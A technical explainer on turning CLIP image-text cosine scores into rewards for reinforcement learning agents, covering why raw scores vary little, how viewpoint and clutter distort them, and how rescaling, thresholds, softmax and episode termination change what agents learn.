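# Turning raw image-text cosine similarity into a usable reward for reinforcement learning

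## What does the agent receive when its reward is an image-text cosine?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. Somebody has to supply the rule that computes this number. The rule is easy to write for the standard task of making a simulated humanoid robot stand up, where the reward depends on the height of the robot's centre of mass. Kneeling is harder to put into code, and sitting in the lotus position is harder still. Paying people to judge the agent's attempts quickly gets expensive.

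A vision-language model trained on captioned pictures can score how well an image matches a sentence. A researcher can therefore describe the goal in plain words, give the model an image of the scene at every step, and use the score as the agent's reward. But the score wasn't designed to be a reward. In its raw form, it barely changes as the agent gets closer to the goal, and it also changes for reasons unrelated to the goal. Researchers have proposed several ways to transform the score, and judging them requires knowing what the raw number is and how it reaches the agent.

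### The cosine score

The score usually comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP then rescales these vectors, called embeddings, to length 1, so they all lie on the surface of the same sphere.

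For two vectors of length 1, the dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is the cosine score. The score is 1 when the image and text vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training decides which pictures land near which sentences. The procedure takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes all N × N cosines between the images and the texts. N of these belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. A softmax then turns scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Write $s_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $u_j$ for the embedding of text $j$. The probability that the softmax gives to the right text for image $i$ is

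$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

and the loss for that image is $-\log p_i$, which shrinks towards zero as the right text takes all the probability. A second loss swaps the roles and compares each text with all N images. Training lowers the average of the two. The method is contrastive because a pair counts as well matched only by comparison with the rest of the batch, and the batch was large: Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time.

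The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small gaps between cosines count, with smaller values making them count for more. CLIP needs it. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, print the loss without a temperature, which is equivalent to setting $\tau = 1$. That is fine as a sketch, but cosines cannot differ by more than 2, so with 32,767 wrong texts in the batch the right one could never get more than about 0.02% of the probability, however good the encoders. Radford and colleagues let training adjust the temperature, starting from 0.07, and capped the factor multiplying the cosines at 100, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.01$. At that setting, a lead of 0.15 over every other text in the batch is enough to give the right text 99% of the probability. Small differences between cosines can therefore carry a lot of information if they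 are magnified.

The standard use of CLIP, classifying a picture, depends only on the order of that picture's scores. One embeds a sentence for each candidate class and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with the picture, whether that cosine is 0.31 or 0.24. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the text embeddings as the fixed weights of a classifier.

### The agent and its return

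At each time step the agent is in some state (for the humanoid, roughly the position and motion of its body), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and learning means changing the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop, often after a fixed number of steps. The agent does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the expected return, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define as the discounted sum of the rewards to come. For an episode of T steps this is

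$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Now let $s$ be the embedding of the current frame and $g$ the embedding of the goal prompt, the sentence that describes the state the agent should reach. The raw reward is

$$r = s \cdot g$$

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) calls the image-text cosine "a very basic way" to get a reward out of CLIP. It is also a common way. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, gives this cosine as the usual definition of a reward from a vision-language model, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses it without further processing as one of its baselines.

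The agent receives one number per frame. The learning algorithm gets no other information about the sentence, such as which parts of it the image doesn't match yet or which limb to move. A CLIP classifier compares one image with several sentences, whereas here the sentence stays fixed while the image changes. The agent gets the raw cosine, without any comparison to other sentences or division by the temperature. CLIP's training did include comparisons of many images with one text, but those images came from all over the internet, and telling apart two frames of the same robot a split second apart requires a much finer distinction.

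### From frame to stored reward

Rocamonde and colleagues give pseudocode for the whole loop, which runs as follows.

1. Before training starts, the text encoder embeds the goal prompt. This happens once, since the sentence never changes.
2. The agent acts in the simulator. Each transition (state, action, next state) goes into a buffer without a reward.
3. When the buffer is full, the program renders the states as images, the image encoder embeds them, and a dot product with the stored text embedding gives each its score.
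4. The transitions move, together with their rewards, to a second buffer, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from there.

Both encoders stay frozen. In the humanoid experiments, the first buffer held 3,200 transitions, each episode lasted 100 steps, the discount factor was 0.95, and training ran for 10 million steps. The delay between acting and scoring does no harm because the algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns from stored experience.

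A plain dot product is attractive partly because it is quick to compute, which matters over ten million steps. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that scoring one frame takes about 5 milliseconds with a small CLIP model on a graphics processor, against about 2 seconds with a model that first writes a caption. Scored one at a time, ten million frames would take about 14 hours with the CLIP model and more than seven months with the captioning model. Rocamonde and colleagues used a far larger CLIP model and spread the rendering and scoring over four graphics processors.

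Their results are the best evidence that the raw reward can work, but they also show that it fails easily. With only the cosine to a single sentence as its reward, the humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, each with a success rate of 100%. A human rater, one of the authors, watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps. The success rate was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for both crossed arms and standing on one leg. The kneeling result also depended on the size of the model. The success rate was 100% with the largest CLIP model public at the time and 0% with each of three smaller ones.

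### Four frames of a robot

A small example with invented numbers shows where the raw cosine fails as a reward. The goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling", with embedding $g$. The baseline prompt, which describes the scene in its default state without the goal, is "a humanoid robot", with embedding $b$. Both prompts come from Rocamonde and colleagues. Their cosine, $g \cdot b$, is 0.85. The last column gives the return of an agent that spends a whole 100-step episode in the given frame and receives the raw reward, with a discount factor of 0.95.

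| Frame | Cosine to goal prompt (raw reward) | Cosine to baseline prompt | Return over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.240 | 0.250 | 4.77 |
| Crouching | 0.255 | 0.250 | 5.07 |
| Kneeling | 0.270 | 0.250 | 5.37 |
| Standing, closer to the camera | 0.275 | 0.285 | 5.47 |

These numbers are realistic in size. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports cosines from a small CLIP model for 22,000 images, paired with their real captions and with altered ones. The median was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. This somewhat understates the gap, because for 43% of the images the alteration came after the point in the caption where CLIP stops reading. Scores in this range are normal for CLIP-type encoders, whose cosines, according to *ReCAST* (2026), concentrate in a narrow positive band.

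The first three rows are in the right order, with kneeling scoring highest and standing lowest, so the reward does increase towards the goal, but only slightly. A robot that stands still for the whole episode collects 89% of what a kneeling robot collects. All four frames lie between 74 and 76 degrees from the goal prompt, and going from upright to kneeling changes the angle by less than two degrees. The learning algorithm has to find that difference in noisy estimates of the return, at a stage of training when most episodes consist of falling over. The first fault is therefore the small dynamic range. The gap between the lowest and highest reward that the agent's observations receive is only 0.035, on a scale that could in principle run from −1 to 1.

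The last row shows a second, worse fault. The robot is standing, as in the first row, but nearer to the camera, and it scores higher than the robot that kneels. The idea behind the number is that a robot that fills more of the picture fits any sentence about a robot better. The baseline column is consistent with this, since moving closer raised both cosines by 0.035, while kneeling raised only the cosine to the goal prompt, by 0.030. The score therefore has a large task-irrelevant component, meaning variation that comes from things other than progress on the task, such as viewpoint, lighting or texture. In the example, this component outweighs the effect of kneeling. An agent that maximises the raw reward will walk up to the camera and stand there if it discovers that doing so scores higher.

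A robot can get a close-up by approaching the camera only if the camera doesn't move with it. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced the simulator's default camera, which follows the robot, with a fixed one, so a close-up was possible, but their robot knelt as intended. They did find that the scene's appearance had a large effect on success. With the simulator's original rendering, the kneeling task had a 36% success rate. More realistic colours for the robot and its background raised this to 91%, and the new camera position raised it to 100%. The task, goal prompt and reward formula were the same each time.

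Five fixes recur in the literature, each of which changes the cosine before the agent receives it as a reward. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) uses a softmax reward, which replaces the cosine with the probability that a softmax over a fixed set of prompts assigns to the goal prompt. Goal-baseline projection, which Rocamonde and colleagues introduced as goal-baseline regularization, scores an image by its position along the direction from the baseline prompt's embedding to the goal prompt's. A thresholded reward is 1 when a score exceeds a chosen value and 0 otherwise. Per-episode normalisation rescales the scores in each episode using statistics such as their mean and spread. A difference reward subtracts an earlier frame's score from the current frame's, so it rewards the agent for making progress rather than for staying where the score is high.

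## Why do raw scores vary so little, and what makes them vary?

In the four-frame example, kneeling raised the robot's cosine score by 0.030. CLIP's training loss multiplies cosines by about 100, so a gap of that size favors the better match by about 20 to 1. The agent receives the unmultiplied cosine, so its reward changes only in the second decimal place.

### The loss fixes gaps, not levels

The contrastive loss depends only on the gaps between the scores in a batch. Write $a_j$ for the cosine between one image and text $j$, and add the same number $k$ to all of them:

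$$\frac{\exp((a_i+k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((a_j+k)/\tau)} = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)}$$

Adding a constant $k$ to every similarity multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(k/\tau)$, so the factor cancels. Matching pairs could therefore score near 0.3 or near 0.7 with the same loss, as long as the gaps between scores stayed the same.

CLIP's loss stays the same if one constant is added to every score in the batch, but not if each image gets its own constant. Raising all of one image's scores equally would leave the softmax over texts for that image unchanged. But CLIP's second loss compares images for each text, and there the image would rank higher against the others without matching the text any better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* proves the equivalent result for a related loss. Training that only compares answers to the same prompt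 leaves a separate offset for every prompt, so a score of 0.8 under one prompt can't be compared with a score of 0.8 under another.

The loss also explains why the gaps stay small. Suppose the right text scores higher than each of the 32,767 wrong texts in CLIP's batch by the same amount, and the multiplier is 100.

| Lead in cosine | Odds against one wrong text | Probability of the right text | Loss |
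|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 148 to 1 | 0.45% | 5.40 |
| 0.10 | 22,000 to 1 | 40% | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 million to 1 | 99% | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 485 million to 1 | 99.99% | 0.00007 |

Once matching pairs score about 0.15 higher than mismatches, the training loss is almost zero. Encoders that scored matching pairs at 0.9 and mismatches at −0.5 would have practically the same loss as encoders with a gap of 0.2.

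A small gap is enough only because the multiplier is large. With a multiplier of 10, the encoders would need a gap of 1.5 to get the same 99%. But training also adjusts the multiplier, and the loss depends only on the multiplier times the gap, so raising the multiplier has the same effect as widening the gap. PickScore, a CLIP-type model tuned on people's choices between images, has a learned multiplier of about 98.9, according to *ReCAST*.

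A formula for the ideal case shows how narrow the band can be. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* works out which scores minimise a comparison loss if the model is free to give any pair any score. When the wrong captions come from other images, as they do in CLIP's batches, the best score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often the caption occurs with this image than it occurs in general. Applied to CLIP with its multiplier of 100, this gives

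$$\text{cosine} = C + 0.01 \, \ln\frac{p(\text{text} \mid \text{image})}{p(\text{text})}$$

With an ideal encoder, a caption that is a million times more likely to appear with its own picture than in general would score only 0.14 higher than a caption whose probability doesn't depend on the picture. Real encoders fall short of this ideal, but the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

It also suggests why progress on a task moves the score so little. The same work includes a simplified model in which a caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect in its details, with errors equally common for every topic and image. A scorer trained against wrong captions taken from other images then learns to recognise the topic, and the term for correctness cancels out completely. Real captions carry some information about details, since people write "kneeling" more often under pictures of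 kneeling. But a standing robot and a kneeling robot share nearly all of their topic, and a batch of random internet pictures rarely contains both.

An experiment in the same work, using a different model, suggests the same thing. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of another image. It reached 99% accuracy on that task but scored 0.559 on a benchmark of better and worse answers about the same image, slightly below the untrained model's 0.563. The training had also amplified a preference for certain lengths and styles, a shortcut that partly explains the poor result.

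### Images and texts lie in separate regions

The loss does not determine the common level of the scores. *ReCAST* attributes this level to the image embeddings occupying one cone and the text embeddings another, which makes every image-text cosine close to the cosine of the angle between the cones.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). In their account, a neural network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone even before training. Two networks with different random weights produce different cones, and contrastive training at a low temperature keeps the cones apart.

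Later work disputes the cause of the modality gap. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), attribute it to an information imbalance: a picture shows far more than its caption mentions, so the encoders cannot bring the two fully together. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, in *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), argue that the contrastive loss creates a gap even when the other proposed causes are removed. Both accounts could be partly right, since a gap present at the start may persist for a different reason from the one that produced it.

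A small construction shows why training can tolerate a gap. Take any set of image and text embeddings of length 1, shrink them slightly, and give them one extra coordinate, equal to $+h$ for every image and $-h$ for every text, so that all lengths are 1 again. A cosine that used to be $a$ becomes

$$(1-h^2)\,a - h^2$$

With $h = 0.4$, the centres of the two groups move 0.8 apart along the new coordinate. A matching pair that scored 0.50 drops to 0.26, and a mismatched pair that scored 0.35 drops to 0.134. Both scores fall a lot, but the gap between them only shrinks from 0.15 to 0.126, and a 19% higher multiplier would restore it.

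The distance between the cones sets the overall level of the scores, while the cones' width determines how much the scores vary. If the axes of the cones are 75 degrees apart and the angle between each image and its text is within three degrees of that, all cosines lie between 0.21 and 0.31. Moving the cones closer together would raise the scores without making them much more informative.

### How wide the band is in practice

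*ReCAST* reports what happens when training deliberately pushes such scores up. It tunes an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on a mix of rewards that includes three cosine-based scores: one from CLIP and two from models tuned on human preferences, HPSv2 and PickScore. The table gives average scores before and after training, with a range where the paper's two training methods gave different results. PickScore multiplies its cosines by about 3.80, so the table converts its scores back to cosines.

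| Encoder | Prompts that ask for written words | Prompts that specify objects, counts and colours |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 0.271 → 0.313–0.320 | 0.240 → 0.299 |
| HPSv2 | 0.195 → 0.288–0.303 | 0.213 → 0.312–0.313 |
| PickScore | 0.20 → 0.23–0.24 | 0.21 → 0.24 |

Training that aimed partly to raise the CLIP score changed the average by at most 0.06. *ReCAST* also reports a minimum CLIP score of 0.26 across all trained checkpoints, which is probably the lowest checkpoint average rather than the lowest score of any single image. Averages can be lower without this training, since the untuned generator averages 0.240 on one set of prompts.

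For photographs, the median score is 0.303 for true captions and 0.294 for altered ones, but the drops in individual pairs are skewed. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* typically alters a caption by changing a colour, a number or a spatial word, or by replacing its ending with another caption's. Only a quarter of the 22,000 pairs lost 0.008 or more. Excluding the 43% of pairs in which the altered words never reached CLIP, the share is still under half. Even after multiplication by 100, a drop of 0.008 corresponds to odds of only 2.2 to 1 in favour of the true caption, so a wrong colour often has little effect on the score.

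In one test in the same work, a pair's score was a poor indicator of its quality. The researchers trained reward models on the quarter of captions with the highest CLIP scores, a random quarter, and the quarter with the lowest. The accuracies were 0.685, 0.698 and 0.678 respectively on one benchmark, and 0.670, 0.686 and 0.682 on another, so choosing high-scoring captions was no better than choosing at random.

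All of these numbers come from varied pictures. An agent's frames show the same robot in the same room, so their embeddings lie much closer together, and this limits the scores further. Let $q$ be the average cosine between two frames. The average squared distance of the frames from their common mean is then $1-q$, and the scores can only vary through the part of this spread that lies along the goal prompt's embedding. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the embeddings have 512 entries, as in a small CLIP model. If the spread were equal in all directions, the standard deviation of the scores would be

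$$\sqrt{0.1/512} \approx 0.014$$

The value of $q$ is made up, and real spread is never equal in all directions, but we should expect scores for frames that look alike to span only a few hundredths.

### A constant, a task part and the rest

The score of a frame $x$ splits into three parts:

$$\text{score}(x) = c + t(x) + n(x)$$

The constant $c$ is the average score over the frames the agent encounters. The task part $t(x)$ is the average score of all frames with the same progress as $x$, minus $c$. The task-irrelevant part $n(x)$ is the rest of the score. It averages zero at every level of progress, so the variances of $t$ and $n$ add up to the variance of the score.

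For simplicity, the four-frame example uses the first standing frame's score, 0.240, as the constant. Relative to that frame, crouching adds a task part of 0.015 and kneeling adds one of 0.030. Moving closer to the camera adds 0.035, which is irrelevant to the task. The constant is by far the largest part, but the agent can't use it to tell which frame is better because it is the same in every frame.

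The sign of a raw score doesn't show how well it tracks progress either. A score that climbed steadily from −0.4 to −0.2 as a robot completed its task would rank every frame correctly. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores of several image-text models along a run in which a simulated robot arm successfully presses a button. The scores of two models adapted for robot control, LIV and FuRL, stayed below zero throughout. The paper takes this as a sign that image and text are still misaligned, but the negative values alone don't show that. The real problem is that the curves fluctuate and often fall while the arm gets closer to the button.

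The constant can also differ between scenes. The same researchers compared images from five tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with the instructions for all five. Images of the pushing task scored low with every instruction, including their own, even after the researchers retrained the encoder. They attribute this to the scene, which is almost empty apart from the arm and gives the model little to match with any sentence. A score that would be poor for opening a drawer may therefore be good for pushing.

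### What the irrelevant part consists of

Viewpoint is the best-documented source of variation. Zhou and colleagues rendered their five tasks (pressing a button from above, pushing an object, and opening a door, a drawer and a window) from three camera positions and embedded the images with CLIP. They then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The images grouped by camera position rather than by task. CLIP's embeddings of a door and a drawer seen from the same side were more alike than its embeddings of the same door seen from two sides.

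The map shows which images are neighbours, but t-SNE distorts larger distances, so the map can't be used to measure how many times stronger the effect of viewpoint is than the effect of the task. The grouping of images also doesn't prove that the score for a particular sentence changes, since the images might differ in directions unrelated to that sentence. To test this, the researchers took a successful run and switched the camera every five steps, and the raw score jumped with the switches. Even with a fixed camera, the score was erratic and often dropped as the arm approached the goal in successful runs. The researchers present these results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the jumps.

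CLIP also had trouble telling the tasks apart by their instructions. The five kinds of image showed only a weak tendency to score highest with their own instructions, and many scores for the wrong instruction were high.

Appearance also matters, as Rocamonde and colleagues found when they gave their kneeling humanoid realistic colours. That result shows the effect on learning rather than on the score, so the colours may have strengthened the task-related part of the score, reduced the irrelevant part, or both.

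Zhou and colleagues explain geometrically how clutter lowers a score. An embedding has a fixed length, so the more of it clutter takes up, the less remains for everything else, including whatever matches the goal prompt. For example, if a frame scores 0.270, clutter might add a component of length 0.2 to its embedding, at right angles to both the original embedding and the goal prompt's. Rescaling the result to length 1 divides the score by 1.02, so it falls by 0.005 to 0.265 even though the agent did nothing wrong.

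The derivation assumes that clutter is roughly at right angles to the goal prompt, as random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be, but the remaining overlap is large enough to matter. In 512 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.044 along any given direction, so clutter of length 0.2 shifts the score up or down by about 0.009. That is more than the 0.005 the derivation accounts for, and nearly a third of the gain from kneeling. Also, much irrelevant variation, such as the close-up in the four-frame example, is not random.

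Irrelevant variation in the score does more harm when the agent can control it. Flickering light or a camera that switches at random makes the reward noisy, but the agent can average over that noise with enough experience. If the agent controls its distance from the camera, however, it can learn to change that distance just to raise the score. The robot arm in the camera tests cannot move the camera, so viewpoint is only a source of noise there. The tests show how sensitive the score is to viewpoint, but not that an agent would exploit that sensitivity.

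Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing the effect of viewpoint helps an agent learn. They collected 500 images of the simulated tasks from many camera positions and retrained CLIP's image encoder alongside a second encoder, so that one captured the scene and the other the viewpoint. To enforce the split, they trained a third network to reconstruct an image from a scene embedding taken from a different viewpoint and a viewpoint embedding taken from a different scene. After retraining, the scene embeddings grouped by task, the scores stayed steady when the camera switched, and the images matched their own instructions more clearly.

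With the rest of the method unchanged, agents trained with the original encoder did consistently worse than agents trained with the new one. The gap was severe on a second set of tasks, which used a different robot and weren't included in the retraining. This is the most direct evidence that irrelevant variation harms learning as well as making the curves untidy. But the agents also received a reward of 1 whenever they completed the task, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would learn from the image-text score alone.

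### Stretching the scale cures only one fault

A small dynamic range is easy to fix by multiplying the scores by 100, or by subtracting the lowest score from each of them and dividing by the range so that the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Frame | Raw score | Multiplied by 100 | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.240 | 24.0 | 0.00 |
| Crouching | 0.255 | 25.5 | 0.43 |
| Kneeling | 0.270 | 27.0 | 0.86 |
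| Standing, closer to the camera | 0.275 | 27.5 | 1.00 |

The rescaled reward covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and standing far from the camera no longer earns most of what kneeling earns. But moving closer to the camera still earns more than kneeling, whose gain over the first frame is only 0.86 times as large. This ratio is the same in all three columns because rescaling multiplies the task-related and irrelevant parts by the same factor.

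Squaring or exponentiating the score doesn't help either. Any function that increases with the score keeps the frames in the same order, so the close-up still ranks above the kneeling robot. Ranking the kneeling robot higher requires information that the score doesn't contain, which in this example is the cosine to the baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot". Subtracting that cosine from the raw score gives 0.020 for kneeling, 0.005 for crouching and −0.010 for both the near and far standing frames.

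## Which changes to a reward alter what the agent learns?

Rescaling the four frames' scores preserved their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If every episode has the same length, rescaling also does not change which policy has the highest expected return.

### Multiplying and adding in episodes of fixed length

Suppose every episode lasts T steps, and the program replaces each reward $r$ with $ar + c$, where $a$ is positive and $c$ is any number. The new return is

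$$G' = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,(a\,r_{k+1}+c) = a\,G + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term contains no states or actions, so it is the same for every policy. A policy with expected return $J$ now has expected return $aJ$ plus that fixed amount. Because $a$ is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 steps, the fraction equals 19.88, so subtracting 0.240 from every score lowers every policy's return by 4.77.

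*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same holds for episodes that never end, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1. Without discounting, the constant would add up to infinity.

### When the agent can end the episode

If episodes differ in length, the constant no longer cancels. It adds $c(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of an episode of L steps, which grows with L when $c$ is positive. The agent therefore gains by prolonging episodes if the constant is positive and by ending them sooner if it is negative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of an agent on a grid that receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step becomes +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

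Raw image-text cosines are nearly always positive, which matters when the agent's actions can end an episode early. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it, and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward teaches balancing, because longer episodes collect more reward. An unrelated prompt, such as one about a bowl of soup, would work as well as one about an upright pole, as long as its cosine stayed positive. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the termination rule and ran every CartPole episode for 200 steps.

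An agent can partly learn a task from a reward that carries no information about it. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning, in which an agent earns reward when a discriminator, a network normally trained to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, classifies its behaviour as the expert's. They left the discriminator untrained, so every step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and outscored an agent trained to copy the expert directly. If failure ends the episode, an agent earns more of a constant positive reward by avoiding failure, so a good result with a cosine reward may not depend on the cosine at all. Training a second agent on a constant reward would show how much of the result comes from the termination rule.

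Positive rewards do harm when success ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second, earning about 0.30, and then to the goal, earning about 0.48. Going back from the second state to the first earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77, but an agent that goes back once before finishing collects the 0.30 twice and gets 1.06.

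MountainCar, another standard problem, has this structure, since a car has to climb a hill and the episode normally ends at the top. Rocamonde and colleagues made the top an absorbing state, which the car can't leave. Reaching the top no longer cuts off the reward, and nothing the agent does afterwards can affect the return.

Subtracting a constant can cause the opposite problem. If the program subtracts 0.260 from the example's scores, standing earns −0.020 per step, crouching −0.005 and kneeling 0.010. If falling over ended the episode, a robot that had not yet discovered kneeling would do best to fall immediately. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this effect on a simulated pendulum, where the agent learns to end the episode early to avoid further negative rewards. A common remedy is an alive bonus, a positive constant added to the reward at every step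 until the episode ends.

Fixing the episode length is simpler, but the agent can also keep receiving the constant after the episode ends, either step by step or as a single sum on the last step. For a constant of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.95, that sum is 0.95 × 0.25 / 0.05 = 4.75. Kostrikov and colleagues tried both forms with a learned reward for the steps after the episode, and found the single sum much less stable.

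### When the scale matters

Multiplying the reward by a positive number is harmless only if the reward is all that the agent maximises. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained the humanoid, also pays the agent for acting randomly. In Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the objective is the expected value of

$$\sum_t \big[r_t + \alpha H_t\big]$$

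where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy in the current state, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions. The number $\alpha$ sets the price of randomness. The literature often calls it a temperature, but Rocamonde and colleagues call it the entropy coefficient, which avoids confusion with the temperature that divides cosines. Multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\alpha$ by 100.

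Suppose an agent chooses once between a frame that scores 0.270 and one that scores 0.240. Under this objective, the best policy picks each frame with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Rocamonde and colleagues used for MountainCar, the agent picks the better frame only 57% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 95%, and multiplying them by 100 makes the agent pick the better frame practically always. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change any of these percentages.

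The reward gaps add up over longer tasks. If a single action determined whether the agent knelt or stood for a whole 100-step episode, the choice would change the total reward by 0.60, enough for the agent to choose the higher-reward action 99.7% of the time if the entropy terms were equal. But a single motor command rarely determines the pose for a whole episode.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm of that name, tested different reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. When rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniformly random and failed to exploit them. When they were too large, the robot learned quickly at first, but then stopped exploring and got stuck in poor behaviour. The researchers found that reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task.

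Haarnoja and colleagues later removed most of this tuning by letting the algorithm adjust $\alpha$ until the policy's average entropy matches a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual practice now. Once $\alpha$ has settled, the reward scale should hardly matter, because rewards 100 times larger lead to an $\alpha$ 100 times larger. If the coefficient is fixed, it matters whether the agent gets raw cosines or cosines multiplied by 100.

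Scale also matters when the designer adds the cosine to another reward. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 0.05 per step for the effort of holding a kneeling pose. Kneeling raises the raw score by only 0.030, so the robot gets more total reward by standing. If the program multiplies the score by 100 but leaves the penalty unchanged, kneeling adds 3.0 and the penalty is negligible. The proof for fixed-length episodes applies to rescaling the total reward, but here the program has rescaled only part of it.

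Even when the best policy stays the same, the reward's level and scale can make it harder to find. Soft actor-critic trains a neural network to estimate returns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. In the four-frame example, a network that predicted the average return, 5.17, for every frame would have 99.7% less squared error than one that predicted zero. The remaining 0.3% comes from the differences between the frames' returns, which the agent needs to learn which frame is better.

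Subtracting a constant from the rewards removes the level they share, so training can focus on the differences between them. Multiplying the rewards then makes those differences large compared with the network's typical errors, if those errors don't grow in proportion. How much this helps depends on the optimiser and its settings. A narrow range of rewards doesn't always prevent learning, since the humanoid learned five tasks from unscaled cosines.

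### Changes that bend the scale

A non-linear change can alter the best policy even if it never reverses the order of two frames. In the humanoid example, suppose one robot crouches for ten steps while another stands for five and then kneels for five. The comparison between them comes out differently under the raw cosine, the softmax reward against the baseline prompt at a temperature of 0.01, and a thresholded reward given when the softmax reward exceeds 0.8.

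| Reward | Standing | Crouching | Kneeling | Ten crouching | Five standing, five kneeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.270 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Softmax reward | 0.269 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 6.22 | 5.75 |
| Thresholded reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The raw totals are equal, but the softmax total is higher for crouching and the thresholded total is higher for kneeling. These totals are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, the raw total would be slightly higher for crouching (2.05 against 2.03) because the kneeling comes late.

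All three rewards rank kneeling highest and none ranks crouching below standing, but they differ in how much they reward crouching. The raw reward puts crouching halfway between standing and kneeling. The softmax reward gives crouching 58% of the gain from standing to kneeling, so the robot would have to kneel for six of the ten steps to earn more than it would by crouching throughout. With the threshold, crouching earns no more than standing, so one kneeling step is enough.

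The same arithmetic applies to risky actions. Suppose a robot can either crouch, which always succeeds, or attempt to kneel, which leaves it kneeling or standing with equal probability. The raw cosine makes the robot indifferent between the two, the softmax reward makes it crouch, and the thresholded reward makes it attempt to kneel. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses a similar gamble to show that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the best action. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, so the risky action earns 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but the risky action earns −0.5 on average.

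A designer who picks a softmax or a threshold is also deciding how much partial success should count. For example, only the designer can say whether ten steps of crouching are better than five steps of kneeling.

### Measuring a reward without training an agent

Researchers can compare a transformed score with a ground-truth reward without training an agent on either. A common measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, introduced by Gleave and colleagues. It ignores differences that never affect the best policy in a discounted task that never ends. These include scale, offset and potential-based shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for changes in a function of the state.

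To compute the distance, one first converts each reward to a standard form, $C(R)$, which cancels any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state before action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it, and the expectation averages over randomly drawn states and actions, written in capitals. One then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

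$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

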